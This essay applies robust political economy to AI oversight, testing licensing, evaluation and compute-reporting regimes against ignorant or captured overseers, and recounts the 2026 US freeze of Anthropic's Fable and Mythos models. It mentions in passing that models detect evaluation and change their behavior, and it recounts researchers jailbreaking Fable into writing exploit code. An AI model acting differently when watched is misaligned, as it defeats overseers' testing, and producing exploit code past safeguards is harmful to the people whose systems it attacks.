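# Designing AI oversight institutions that survive incompetent or self-interested overseers

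## What it means for oversight to survive bad overseers

An AI overseer is an outside body, such as a government agency or a private auditor, that licenses the companies building AI models, tests their models and safety practices, or collects reports from them. These companies are called developers, and those building the most capable models are called frontier developers. People who propose an oversight regime usually describe how it would run with staff who understand the technology and want to serve the public. But the regime may never get such staff, or may lose them after two years. A designer therefore also has to ask whether the public would still be better off than with no regime at all if the people running it turned out to be ignorant or self-serving.

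### How overseers go wrong

An overseer has a knowledge problem when it lacks, and may be unable to acquire, the knowledge it needs to decide well. Suppose an agency must judge whether a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. Its engineers run the best test they have, and the model does badly. A month after release, users connect the model to free software the engineers had never heard of, and it does well. A bigger budget would have paid for more runs of the test the engineers knew about, but it might never have led them to test the model with that software. Pennington (2017), in *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets*, calls this condition "radical ignorance": people do not know what they do not know, so they cannot simply look it up.

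In AI, the gap in expertise and resources between overseer and developer is unusually large. Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that the expertise needed to govern frontier models is almost all inside the companies that governments want to regulate. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told a panel that only people with access to advanced chips and plenty of paid model use can do the research that would hold the labs accountable (Broadband Breakfast, *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, 2026). *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points to an earlier obstacle, which is that governments do not yet know whether and how they should regulate AI, so they have no settled basis for deciding which of a developer's secrets to ask for. A drug inspector, by contrast, can demand entry to a factory because lawmakers have already decided what drug makers must do.

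The incentive problem is that the overseer gains from decisions that do not serve the public. For example, an official reviewing a frontier developer's model may hope to work for that developer next year at several times her current salary. She could then approve the model even if she knows it is dangerous.

When this becomes settled practice, the result is regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture can come from money, careers, dependence on the industry for information, or years of sharing its outlook. In a discussion of AI policy, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) recounts the economist George Stigler's classic argument that regulation often reflects the interests of the regulated companies.

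Ignorance and self-interest reinforce each other. An overseer that lacks expertise relies on developers for it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that what companies teach regulators comes mixed with what companies want. Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that delay makes matters worse. A policymaker can often learn what harm a technology does only by letting people use it. Meanwhile, the industry grows and uses its money and jobs to gain political power. By the time the policymaker in Callander's account knows which rule is right, developers may be strong enough to block it, even though she is public-spirited throughout.

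A bad overseer can let through a dangerous model (false approval) or block a safe one (false refusal). Capture can lead to either error. The job-hunting official leans toward false approval. An official who mainly fears blame leans toward false refusal, since she would be blamed for a disaster but not for keeping a useful model from being released. Capture by one company can also lead to refusals of its rivals' models. Callander, for example, expects early entrants to lobby for standards that favor their own technical approach.

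No regime avoids every error of both kinds. A designer can reasonably look for graceful degradation, meaning that results get worse gradually as the overseer gets worse and do not fall below what would happen without the regime.

### From Hume's knaves to robust political economy

Designing for bad officials is an old idea. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorsed the maxim that anyone contriving a system of government should suppose every man "a knave", with no aim but private interest. He admitted that the maxim is "false in fact", but kept it because people behave worse in groups than alone. A man's own party applauds him for whatever helps the party, and in a body that decides by vote, a selfish majority is enough to make the whole body act selfishly. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan later compared this to hiring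 a builder. The client believes the builder is honest, or she would hire somebody else. But when her lawyer drafts the contract, she assumes the builder will cheat her, because the contract is meant to protect her if he does.

Hume's maxim concerns motives. The argument about ignorance comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argued that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. It is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns passing local circumstances that drop out of any statistics a central board could collect. Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although somebody then has to choose the experts. An AI overseer needs both kinds of knowledge. A good panel could master the science of measuring a model's skill at chemistry, but it will have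 trouble finding out what a developer's engineers noticed in the middle of a training run, which is much more like Hayek's local circumstances.

The term "robust" comes from statistics. Levy's *Robust Institutions* (2002) compared Buchanan's approach to constitutions with the statistician John Tukey's approach to data. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, is the best available when the errors follow a normal distribution, but its losses can be arbitrarily large when they don't. Robust methods do slightly worse in the ideal case but limit those losses. Levy thought central planning had the same weakness as least squares because its design depended on the planners' public spirit. When that failed, the planners used their theory to fool the public and enrich themselves.

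Levy put this formally. Let I be an institution, τ the assumption behind its design, and U a measure of how well the institution performs. The institution is robust if there is a finite bound m such that

U(I | τ) − U(I | not τ) < m.

In words, there is a limit to how much the public loses when the assumption is false. For AI oversight, τ would be the assumption that the overseer is competent and public-spirited. Graceful degradation is a stricter standard than Levy's. If having no regime is worth 0, a regime worth 10 with a good overseer and −5 with a bad one has a bounded loss of 15, but the public would do better to abolish it under the bad overseer. A second regime, worth 6 with a good overseer and 1 with a bad one, meets the stricter standard because it is better than no regime even with a bad overseer. However, when the overseer is good, the public gets 4 points less from it than from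 the first regime.

Levy's main concern was motives. Boettke and Leeson (2004), in *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy*, insisted on also dropping the assumption that people have the knowledge they need. They distinguished the easy case for a system, in which its defender assumes whatever conditions make it work, from the hard case, in which the defender assumes bad conditions and checks how much of the system's appeal remains. Leeson and J. Robert Subrick developed the approach in a 2006 article, and Mark Pennington's 2011 book *Robust Political Economy* applied it to subjects from market failure to ecology. Robust political economy is now the study of how institutions perform when the people in them lack knowledge and pursue their own interests.

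The method treats self-interest as a danger worth guarding against, which does not require a low opinion of civil servants. In *Introduction*, a survey of the field's history, Cowen (2016) grants that the evidence does not show that political actors are as self-interested as people in markets. Pennington's 2017 essay adds two rules of fair comparison. An analyst must make the same assumptions about people under every arrangement, and must compare each arrangement with real alternatives rather than an unattainable ideal.

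All these modern authors used the method to defend markets and limited government. Boettke and Leeson argued that liberalism survives the hard case and that socialism fails even an easier one. Pennington argued that private contracting should take priority in the basic structure of society. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* applies the argument to AI and concludes that government cannot regulate the technology effectively, because regulators lack the necessary knowledge and politics would steadily turn limited oversight into expansive control.

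A reader can use the test without accepting that conclusion, because Pennington's own rule of equal treatment applies to developers too. Without a regime, the developer decides whether to release a model, and developers also have limited knowledge and interests of their own. *An Economy of AI Agents* expects that developers may manipulate the information they share, much as banks game their stress tests, and may flout safety procedures that reduce profit. A case against oversight therefore has to compare the overseers' failings with the developers'. Pennington's case for markets also relies heavily on people's freedom to leave arrangements they dislike, but a bystander harmed by someone else's model has no arrangement to leave. Farrant (2004), in *Robust Institutions*, criticizes the method itself, objecting that institutions are only ever robust under particular conditions, and *Robust Against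 Whom?* (2018) reports the charge that the method's users let their politics into the analysis without saying so. None of the works that developed the method deals with AI, so applying it to an AI regime extends their arguments.

### Three regimes

Proposals for AI oversight mostly draw on three kinds of rule, which differ in how much the overseer must know and how much discretion it has. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a rule of thumb that helps compare them: a regulator must learn more when its rules specify exactly what companies must do, and more still when the industry is complicated, and its knowledge soon goes out of date if the industry is changing.

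Under licensing, a developer must give an overseer evidence and get its permission before training or releasing a model. To decide well, the overseer must predict what the model will do in the hands of people who have not used it yet, and Callander thinks such knowledge often comes only from use. It must also estimate what the public would lose by a refusal. Its discretion is very wide, because it can stop the product. In the United States, President Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing requirements for AI models in an executive order of June 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Three months later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would give the government power to block unsafe models.

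An evaluation mandate requires somebody to test a developer's models or audit its safety practices, whether or not permission to release depends on the result. The developer must give the evaluator access to its models or records. The overseer no longer has to forecast everything a model might do, but it must know which dangers are worth testing for and be able to tell a rigorous test from an easy one. It has discretion over those choices and over who does the evaluating. That discretion can be wide, and hard for outsiders to check, even in a voluntary scheme. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that, under the June 2026 order, three agencies are to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes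 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a House bill from the same month that would make audits compulsory for four frontier developers twice a year. However, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) notes that by mid-September no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

Compute reporting requires developers to measure the computing power they use or own and to tell an overseer when a training run or a holding of AI chips passes a threshold. The overseer has to set the threshold sensibly and read the reports, and it can do both without judging whether any model is dangerous. If the law gives it no further powers, it gets a list of who is building what but has almost no discretion over what developers do. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* makes a related point about Europe's duty to report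 serious incidents. Reports protect regulators from models whose dangers they would otherwise have no way of knowing about, but that protection depends on how the law defines an incident. A compute rule likewise depends on how it defines a large run, though it has the advantage that people can count chips and calculations. The United States has already dropped one set of testing and reporting requirements for developers, which President Biden imposed by executive order in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes.

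### One overseer or several

Any of these rules can operate under a centralized design, in which one overseer has the final say, or a polycentric design, in which several overseers act independently with overlapping powers. The term "polycentric" goes back to Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, who in 1961 applied it to the many overlapping local governments of American cities. Elinor Ostrom later made it central to her research on how communities manage shared natural resources. An agency with ten regional offices is not polycentric, because headquarters can take back any authority it gives them.

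*Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (McGinnis, 2016) gives a fuller definition, in which the overlapping authorities adjust to one another and together produce a stable order with efficiencies of scale. That definition assumes too much for judging a design, because it includes the good results we need to test for. The structural part, several authorities with overlapping jurisdictions, is enough to distinguish designs. McGinnis acknowledges that real systems fall short of the ideal. Their members fail to coordinate, and citizens can struggle to work out which official to blame.

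Fear of industry power has led writers on AI to opposite designs. Callander worries that overlapping agencies let companies "venue shop", or choose the most lenient of several overseers. He wants the legislature to give authority to one clearly designated agency before the industry grows too strong. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also predicts that frontier developers will have great influence over regulators, but treats this as a reason to avoid centralized government regulation altogether. Hume noticed a problem with giving power to a single holder. The law fixes the authority of an office, but the ambition and ability of the person in it vary, so power "too great in one hand, may become too little in another".

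Having several overseers complicates some rules more than others. A developer can send the same compute report to three overseers with little more effort than sending it to one. But if several overseers issue licenses, someone has to decide in advance what happens when one grants permission and another refuses.

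## Testing a design against ignorant and self-interested overseers

Voigt (2006), in *Robust political economy*, asked two questions about any policy: would it still work if the decision-makers were not benevolent, and would it still work if their information were limited or one-sided? He applied both to the competition authority that approves or forbids company mergers, a regulator that closely resembles an AI licensor. Farrant and Crampton (2008), in *Robust analytical egalitarianism*, warned against asking the questions separately. Ignorance is the worst thing to assume about an official who means well, but if she may be selfish, they argue, it is worse to assume that she is well informed. An analyst therefore has to test different combinations of motives and information.

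A designer can assemble a test for AI regimes from these economists' work.

### The four-case test

1. State the regime's purpose, precisely enough that someone could tell whether it had failed. "Keep models that would help an amateur make nerve gas off the market" is precise enough. "Promote trustworthy AI" is not.
2. State what would happen without the regime. Developers do some testing anyway, outside researchers find some dangers, and courts can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes.
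3. Run the regime with four different overseers: informed and public-spirited, ignorant and public-spirited, informed and self-interested, and both ignorant and self-interested.
4. For each overseer, record which parts of the regime still work, and compare the result with having no regime.

In *Regulatory Robustness*, Zywicki (2021) calls designing only for informed, public-spirited overseers the "optimization" approach to regulation. Its designers choose well-qualified people, shield them from political and financial pressure, give them information and expect them to solve the problem.

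To test a design against an ignorant overseer, the designer has to specify what the overseer doesn't know. Voigt distinguishes general knowledge ("whenever x happens, y follows") from knowledge of the particular situation. An AI overseer needs general knowledge to decide which test scores predict real harm, and particular knowledge to decide whether the model under review has the ability being tested. It can have one kind without the other. Ignorance can also follow a pattern. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* notes that regulators overreact to vivid or politically prominent risks and neglect others. After a famous cyberattack, an agency might test every model for hacking and hardly any for chemistry.

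There may be no informed overseer for the most capable models. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behavior, and that full access to a model's inner workings does not solve this. If so, cases with ignorant overseers deserve most of a designer's attention.

The record of what still works matters because a regime can fail at its main task and remain useful. If a licensor sells its approvals, the public can learn nothing from a license, but it can still learn from any test results that developers had to publish. Rost rated six existing arrangements partly on whether they degrade gracefully. American courts' use of software to predict reoffending was rated "adequate" on that point, because many states choose among several tools independently and judges provide a further check,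 so no single failure can compromise the whole system. The drawback is that nobody monitors the tools nationally. These are one analyst's ratings, offered as hypotheses.

The four cases are extremes, and results between them may not improve in proportion to the overseer's good intentions. *How Much Benevolence Is Benevolence Enough?* (Leeson 2006) models politicians who care somewhat about the public but cannot trust their colleagues to resist special interests. Each gives in because she expects the others to, and society does no better than it would under entirely selfish politicians. A commission of five such people could likewise do as badly as a selfish one while its members still care about the public.

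### A worked example

Suppose developers finish 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The public loses 100 units when a dangerous model is released and 2 when a safe one is blocked. Without an oversight regime, developers' own tests stop 2 of the 5 dangerous models. The other 3 are released, and the public loses 300 units.

The next case adds a competent and well-intentioned licensor. It misses 10% of the dangerous models and wrongly refuses 5% of the safe ones. The case also assumes that developers stop running their own tests once the licensor is there, so all 5 dangerous models reach it. On average, the licensor lets through half a dangerous model, for a loss of 50, and blocks 4.75 safe ones, for a loss of 9.5. The total loss of 59.5 is about a fifth of the loss without a regime.

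A well-meaning but ignorant licensor does no better than a coin toss. It approves 2.5 dangerous models, a loss of 250, and refuses 47.5 safe ones, a loss of 95. The total loss is 345, so the public would be better off without the licensor. But if developers keep up their own tests, only 3 dangerous models reach the licensor and it approves 1.5 of them. The total loss then falls to 245, which is better than having no regime.

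A self-interested licensor hoping for a job in the industry approves everything, regardless of what it knows. The loss is 500 if developers stop testing and 300 if they continue.

| Overseer | How it decides | Loss if developers stop testing | Loss if they continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 500 | 300 |
| Informed, public-spirited | Misses 10%, wrongly refuses 5% | 59.5 | 39.5 |
| Ignorant, public-spirited | Tosses a coin | 345 | 245 |
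| Informed, self-interested | Approves everything | 500 | 300 |
| Ignorant, self-interested | Approves everything | 500 | 300 |

Whether the regime helps depends largely on whether it displaces other checks, such as developers' own tests. The coin-tossing licensor is better than no regime as long as those tests still stop at least 18% of dangerous models, a little under half of what they stopped before. If the licensor approves everything, any drop in developers' testing leaves the public worse off than with no regime.

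Licensing could lead developers to test less. After a disaster, a licensed developer can point to the government's approval, so its own tests do less to protect it from blame. But a licensor that demands evidence could make developers test more. A designer who doubts the overseer can therefore do some good without improving the overseer, by making sure that approval never excuses a developer from testing or from paying for harm.

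The example leaves out a great deal. It treats every dangerous model as equally dangerous, and it assumes that developers' tests never stop a safe model and that running the licensor costs nothing. The figure of 39.5 also assumes that the licensor's mistakes are unrelated to the developers', which is optimistic if both use the same tests. The example also allows only one application per model. If a refused developer could apply once more, the coin-tossing licensor would approve three-quarters of all models, and with developers no longer testing, 3.75 dangerous models would be released instead of 2.5.

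A licensor's record also looks better than it should because it omits the projects that the licensor deterred. Voigt observes that companies expecting a refusal never propose the merger, so the loss never appears in the authority's files. An erratic AI licensor would likewise deter developers from building some useful models, and nobody would count them.

The result also depends on the loss assigned to a false refusal. With the figures above, a licensor that refused every model would cause the public a loss of only 190, which is less than the loss with no regime. If blocking a safe model counts as a loss of 4 instead of 2, refusing every model causes a loss of 380.

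### Does ignorance limit the damage?

In *Relaxing Benevolence*, a paper on central economic planning, Crampton and Farrant argue that if an official is selfish, the public should prefer her to be ignorant too. The economist Ludwig von Mises had argued that even angels would fail at planning, because planners cannot work out what to produce without market prices.

Crampton and Farrant replace the well-meaning planners with a selfish one who has all the knowledge that Mises said a planner would lack. He knows the most that each buyer would pay and the least that each worker would accept. He runs an efficient economy but keeps nearly all the gains, so everyone else is barely better off than with nothing. Without that knowledge, he has to rely on crude taxes. These shrink the economy but miss much of what people have, so the typical citizen is better off than under the informed planner.

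An ignorant planner might cause a famine by mistake. Crampton and Farrant argue that a selfish planner would then abandon the policy because starving subjects produce little for him to take, and that a benevolent one would abandon it out of concern for them. They make an exception for rulers who want a famine, but think more knowledge would only help such rulers starve their enemies more efficiently. They rank planners from worst to best as selfish and informed, selfish and ignorant, benevolent and ignorant, and benevolent and informed.

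Subrick (2006), in *Back to the BOG, Austrian-style*, replied that they had overstated their result. He used the economist Mancur Olson's example of two bandits. A roving bandit steals everything and moves on, while a stationary bandit builds institutions that make his subjects richer, because he will be taxing them for years. Both are selfish and, in Subrick's telling, fully informed, but people fare better under the stationary bandit because he expects to stay longer and gains more from general prosperity. If he comes to think that richer subjects will rebel, however, he goes back to plundering them. Subrick concluded that an analyst cannot tell how well people will live from a ruler's self-interest and ignorance without also describing the institutions around him. He also objected to judging welfare by the median citizen, since this leaves out most of the information about everybody else.

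In their rejoinder, *Back to the bog?*, Crampton and Farrant (2006) agreed that their example was too stylized for real welfare comparisons and that analysts should spell out the institutions they assume. They had given their planner complete job security, but they doubted that a shorter stay would change much. He would still take everything, and citizens would be even worse off only if he was about to flee and sold the seed corn.

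Subrick has the stronger argument about AI oversight. Crampton and Farrant's planner hurts people by taking from them, and knowledge helps him take more. A licensor hurts people mainly by letting dangerous models through, which requires no knowledge. If an official who only wants to avoid blame for a disaster knows nothing, her safest course is to refuse every model, which produces a loss of 190 in the example. If she is equally selfish but as skilled as the good licensor, she can release most of the safe models at little risk to herself, and the public benefits as the loss falls toward 59.5.

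Their argument is stronger when an overseer can sell what it learns. A corrupt official who understands a developer's technical files knows which secrets a rival or a hacker would pay for. A corrupt expert can also pick a test that she knows a dangerous model will pass and write a convincing report about it. Before giving an overseer deeper access to developers, a designer should ask what a dishonest one would do with it.

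Their assumption that a failing planner retreats is also doubtful for AI. A referee raised a similar objection, noting that many Western economists had badly misjudged the Soviet economy. They replied that professors suffer no consequences for their errors, while a planner sees his economy crumble. But an AI licensor might see no such collapse. Since few models are dangerous, it could approve or reject models at random for years without a disaster and mistake its luck for skill.

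### Objections to the method

Critics charge that the method's users can build their conclusions into their assumptions, and it is easy to see how. Someone can decide against an agency by assuming that it is corrupt and developers are conscientious, or for it by assuming that it is expert and developers are reckless. Picking the worst case also takes judgment. Wisniewski (2011), in *Robust Political Economy and the Question of Motivations*, denies that selfishness is the worst motive, arguing that self-interest makes both liberalism and socialism more robust, and proposes testing other motives. He still finds that liberalism passes and socialism fails, so his paper will not reassure critics who suspect that the method's users choose their answer in advance.

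Cowen defends the framework by separating it from the conclusions Pennington drew with it. He writes that anyone may use it to argue for other institutions, provided they consider how those institutions perform in the worst case. The 100-model example supports him, since the same calculation can come out for or against a coin-tossing licensor depending on what developers do. A designer can guard against hidden assumptions by writing down the baseline and the costs before running the four cases, and by showing which changes would reverse the result.

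Farrant raised a harder problem in his criticism of Levy. A robust design usually relies on rules that bind officials whatever their motives, but somebody has to enforce the rules. An analyst who tacitly assumes that the enforcer is honest is no longer analyzing the worst case. For example, a law that requires a licensor to refuse any model that fails a certain test binds a corrupt licensor only if a court, a legislature or a rival agency will act when the licensor breaks it. No design avoids this problem completely, so the record of a design's test should name the people each safeguard depends on.

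*Robust Against Whom?*, also by Cowen, argues that the method may not protect against particularly bad conduct, because it usually considers people with limited knowledge and limited altruism, not malicious ones. Cowen suggests that, depending on how bad the worst case is, a minimal state could be less robust than some conservative or social democratic alternatives. In the example, the most harmful licensor possible would approve all 5 dangerous models and refuse all 95 safe ones, for a loss of 690. It would need expertise to tell the models apart and malice to choose this outcome. Such an overseer is unlikely, but a designer deciding whether one agency should hold every developer's security secrets should consider someone who would deliberately misuse them.

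### Governments as stewards, and developers left alone

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that governments will handle two kinds of AI risk badly: misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which an AI itself acts against human interests. His reason is that governments have strong incentives to be short-sighted, to compete militarily and to favor small, well-organized groups even when this harms everyone else. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the current officials had left office.

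Nuclear technology is his main precedent. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated, while they raced each other to build nuclear weapons. He expects them to similarly restrict private AI while pushing ahead with military AI.

Tabarrok doubts that careful drafting solves the problem. American environmentalists won the legal powers they asked for in the National Environmental Policy Act, but he argues that those powers now serve the government's usual incentives. He says the law now obstructs clean energy, and that it has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms. He also worries that arguments for one specific AI rule make people more afraid of AI in general, and that politicians will use that fear to promote unrelated bad policies.

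Readers replied that the same test must apply to developers left alone. One, cousin_it, objected that Tabarrok distrusts governments because they look no further than their borders and terms of office, yet would leave the risk to firms that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms take the future into account better than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. For example, a farmer about to retire does not exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm.

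The farmer has an incentive to avoid damaging his own land. But if his chemicals poison a village downstream, the farm's price won't fall unless a court makes the owner pay. A dangerous AI model could likewise harm people other than its developer. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that liability is unlikely to make developers take full account of AI's possible harms, because those harms are so hard to predict. Tabarrok accepts that private incentives are far from perfect, but he asks for a reason to believe that governments can reliably improve them.

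The 100-model example can illustrate such a reason. The baseline loss of 300 assumed that unregulated developers stop 40% of dangerous models. If competition makes them careless and they stop none, the loss without a regime is 500. The coin-tossing licensor, with a loss of 345, would then be an improvement, and even the licensor that approves everything would do no additional harm. Tabarrok's conclusion therefore depends on how well developers behave without oversight, and anyone using the test has to estimate that as carefully as the overseer's failings.

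Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with where AI policy was heading, agreed with Tabarrok that regulation often goes wrong, and told another commenter that he thought regulatory capture was the most likely outcome. He still wanted some regulation because he expected worse without it. He preferred rules that leave officials little discretion, such as requiring developers to publish what their systems can do and why they believe them safe. Richard Ngo replied that he had seen hardly any serious writing on how capture might itself increase the danger, and that governments could be worse than companies at making AI safe. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, is skeptical of AI regulation in general but finds it puzzling that people who expect AI disasters so often oppose targeted laws against them. Tabarrok's argument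 is strongest against regimes that let officials decide who may build AI, and much weaker against a publication requirement, which gives a captured official few favors to grant.

### When the harm cannot be undone

With most regulation, a country can survive a failed regime and replace it, so trial and error is a reasonable way to find good institutions. But if one released model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, reform may come too late, and the public has to rely on whichever overseer is in office at the time.

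If a dangerous release causes a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100, the total loss with no regime is 30,000. With the coin-tossing licensor it is 25,095, even if developers stop testing, so that licensor is now better than no regime, though it was worse when the loss was 100. Losses from false refusals are now too small to matter, and the comparison depends almost entirely on how many dangerous models are released, which is 2.5 with the coin and 3 without a regime. The licensor that approves everything is still worse than no regime, because it can let all 5 be released.

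Some writers would go further and choose whichever option has the least bad worst outcome, a rule called minimax that also underlies the robust statistics from which Levy took his analogy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" covers dangers whose probabilities nobody can assign, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it justifies regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. The principle supports intervening but does not help a designer choose between regimes that incompetent people might run. In the example, minimax favors refusing every model, because the loss never exceeds 190 and refusing requires no skill. Kokotajlo similarly liked a pause in AI development because he thought it would be harder to capture than more complicated rules. However, a selfish official can still sell exemptions from a ban.

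Caution does not require tightening the rules after every alarm. In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, Barlevy (2010) found that policymakers who guard against the worst case do not always react more aggressively to news, although some had inferred that they do.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Matthew Barnett, who also commented on Tabarrok's essay, pointed out that about 0.7% of people die each year and suggested that a one-year pause should have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least that much. This is a demanding standard, because he is in effect counting every death during the pause as one that AI would have prevented. Kokotajlo accepted it for people concerned mainly with those now alive, and thought a well-timed pause would meet it.

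A regime can also limit how fast a developer scales up, instead of either approving or refusing release. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a firm that learns about a technology's dangers both by expanding its use and by waiting. Expanding risks irreversible harm, and waiting delays the benefits. The paper proves that an adjustable cap on the speed of expansion gives the best worst-case guarantee, however the firm learns and whatever its preferences. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This is useful for AI oversight because the overseer can be ignorant of a good deal about the developer. But a captured overseer could still set the cap too high to constrain the developer.

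The oversight regime itself might do the irreversible damage. Ngo feared that regulation strong enough to rule out an AI catastrophe with high confidence would carry a significant risk of totalitarianism. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under a totalitarian government, thought that advanced AI itself made totalitarianism more likely and supported a pause partly for that reason. A designer who takes both fears seriously should apply the irreversibility test to the overseer's powers as well as to the models, by asking whether a later government could take back each power from an overseer that wanted to keep it.

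## Licensing: who may refuse, on what grounds, and what happens by default

Proposals to license AI models usually borrow from drug regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines how well the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier AI. It uses "approval regulation" to mean licensing that depends on tests the regulator requires.

### What a veto gets companies to do

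The main argument for a veto is that it makes companies produce evidence. A regulator usually demands more proof than a company would ask of itself. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the company therefore runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable one has reason to behave well toward an agency that will judge its next drug.

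Companies are less diligent once they have permission. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the drugs' makers had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research after approval. An AI developer might well treat a promise of later safety work the same way, so a licensor should ask for the important tests before it grants a license.

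This argument is weaker if the overseer is bad, because a veto encourages testing only if better evidence improves a developer's chance of approval. Better evidence makes no difference if the licensor tosses a coin or approves everything, as in the 100-model example. A legislature could preserve some of the benefit by requiring the licensor to reject any application that lacks certain tests, and by making developers publish the results. A clerk can check that an application is complete, and outside researchers can interpret results that the licensor doesn't understand.

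### Where frontier AI fits badly

A drug is an identifiable molecule, so data from thousands of patients describe the same product. Carpenter and Ezell point out that developers and customers, by contrast, can change what an AI model can do by retraining it or connecting it to other software, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. The company that offers a model to the public may also differ from the one that built it, and may know much less about it. Even before release, a model poses a risk that an unapproved drug mostly doesn't, because someone could steal the model.

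Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. They have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate its probability from large trials. Nobody has a complete list of the harms a frontier model might cause, let alone their probabilities. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

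A third difficulty is supervision. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI has no comparable workforce. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

They do not rule out approval, but they would have governments learn from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reporting, as the United States did with drugs. A 1906 law let officials inspect and remove drugs already on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. They value the way drug regulation links testing to the veto, and they stress that regulators also need powers after approval, including monitoring and withdrawal. They admit that a catastrophe could happen before governments have finished learning.

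Guha, Lawrence and colleagues assessed licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They found that it is hard to define a standard that holds for every use of a general-purpose model. They also saw problems with supervision and enforcement, and raised the concern that licensing might protect established companies from competition. All four proposals lacked agreed technical standards and an obvious agency to take charge.

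Guha and colleagues also wanted regulators to ask how much danger a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. A widely reported study had found that chatbots could point students toward ways of causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. Models have improved greatly since, so the comparison may no longer hold, but a licensing standard still has to specify what to compare a model's dangers with. A dispute in the summer of 2026 centered on that question.

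### The summer of 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which was meant to give the government an early look at powerful models without a power to refuse them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as covered. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims mandatory licensing but leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

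On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable to the public with filters against hacking requests and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for cyber defense. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company now needed a license to export either model or give foreigners access to it, even inside the United States. Someone close to Anthropic told The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

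An administration official told Axios that Commerce acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had bypassed the model's safeguards. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its defenses.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the claim to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic answered that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an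 obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that Commerce most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

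The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26, and four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models but gave no threshold that another developer could apply. Fable returned on July 1, after almost three weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

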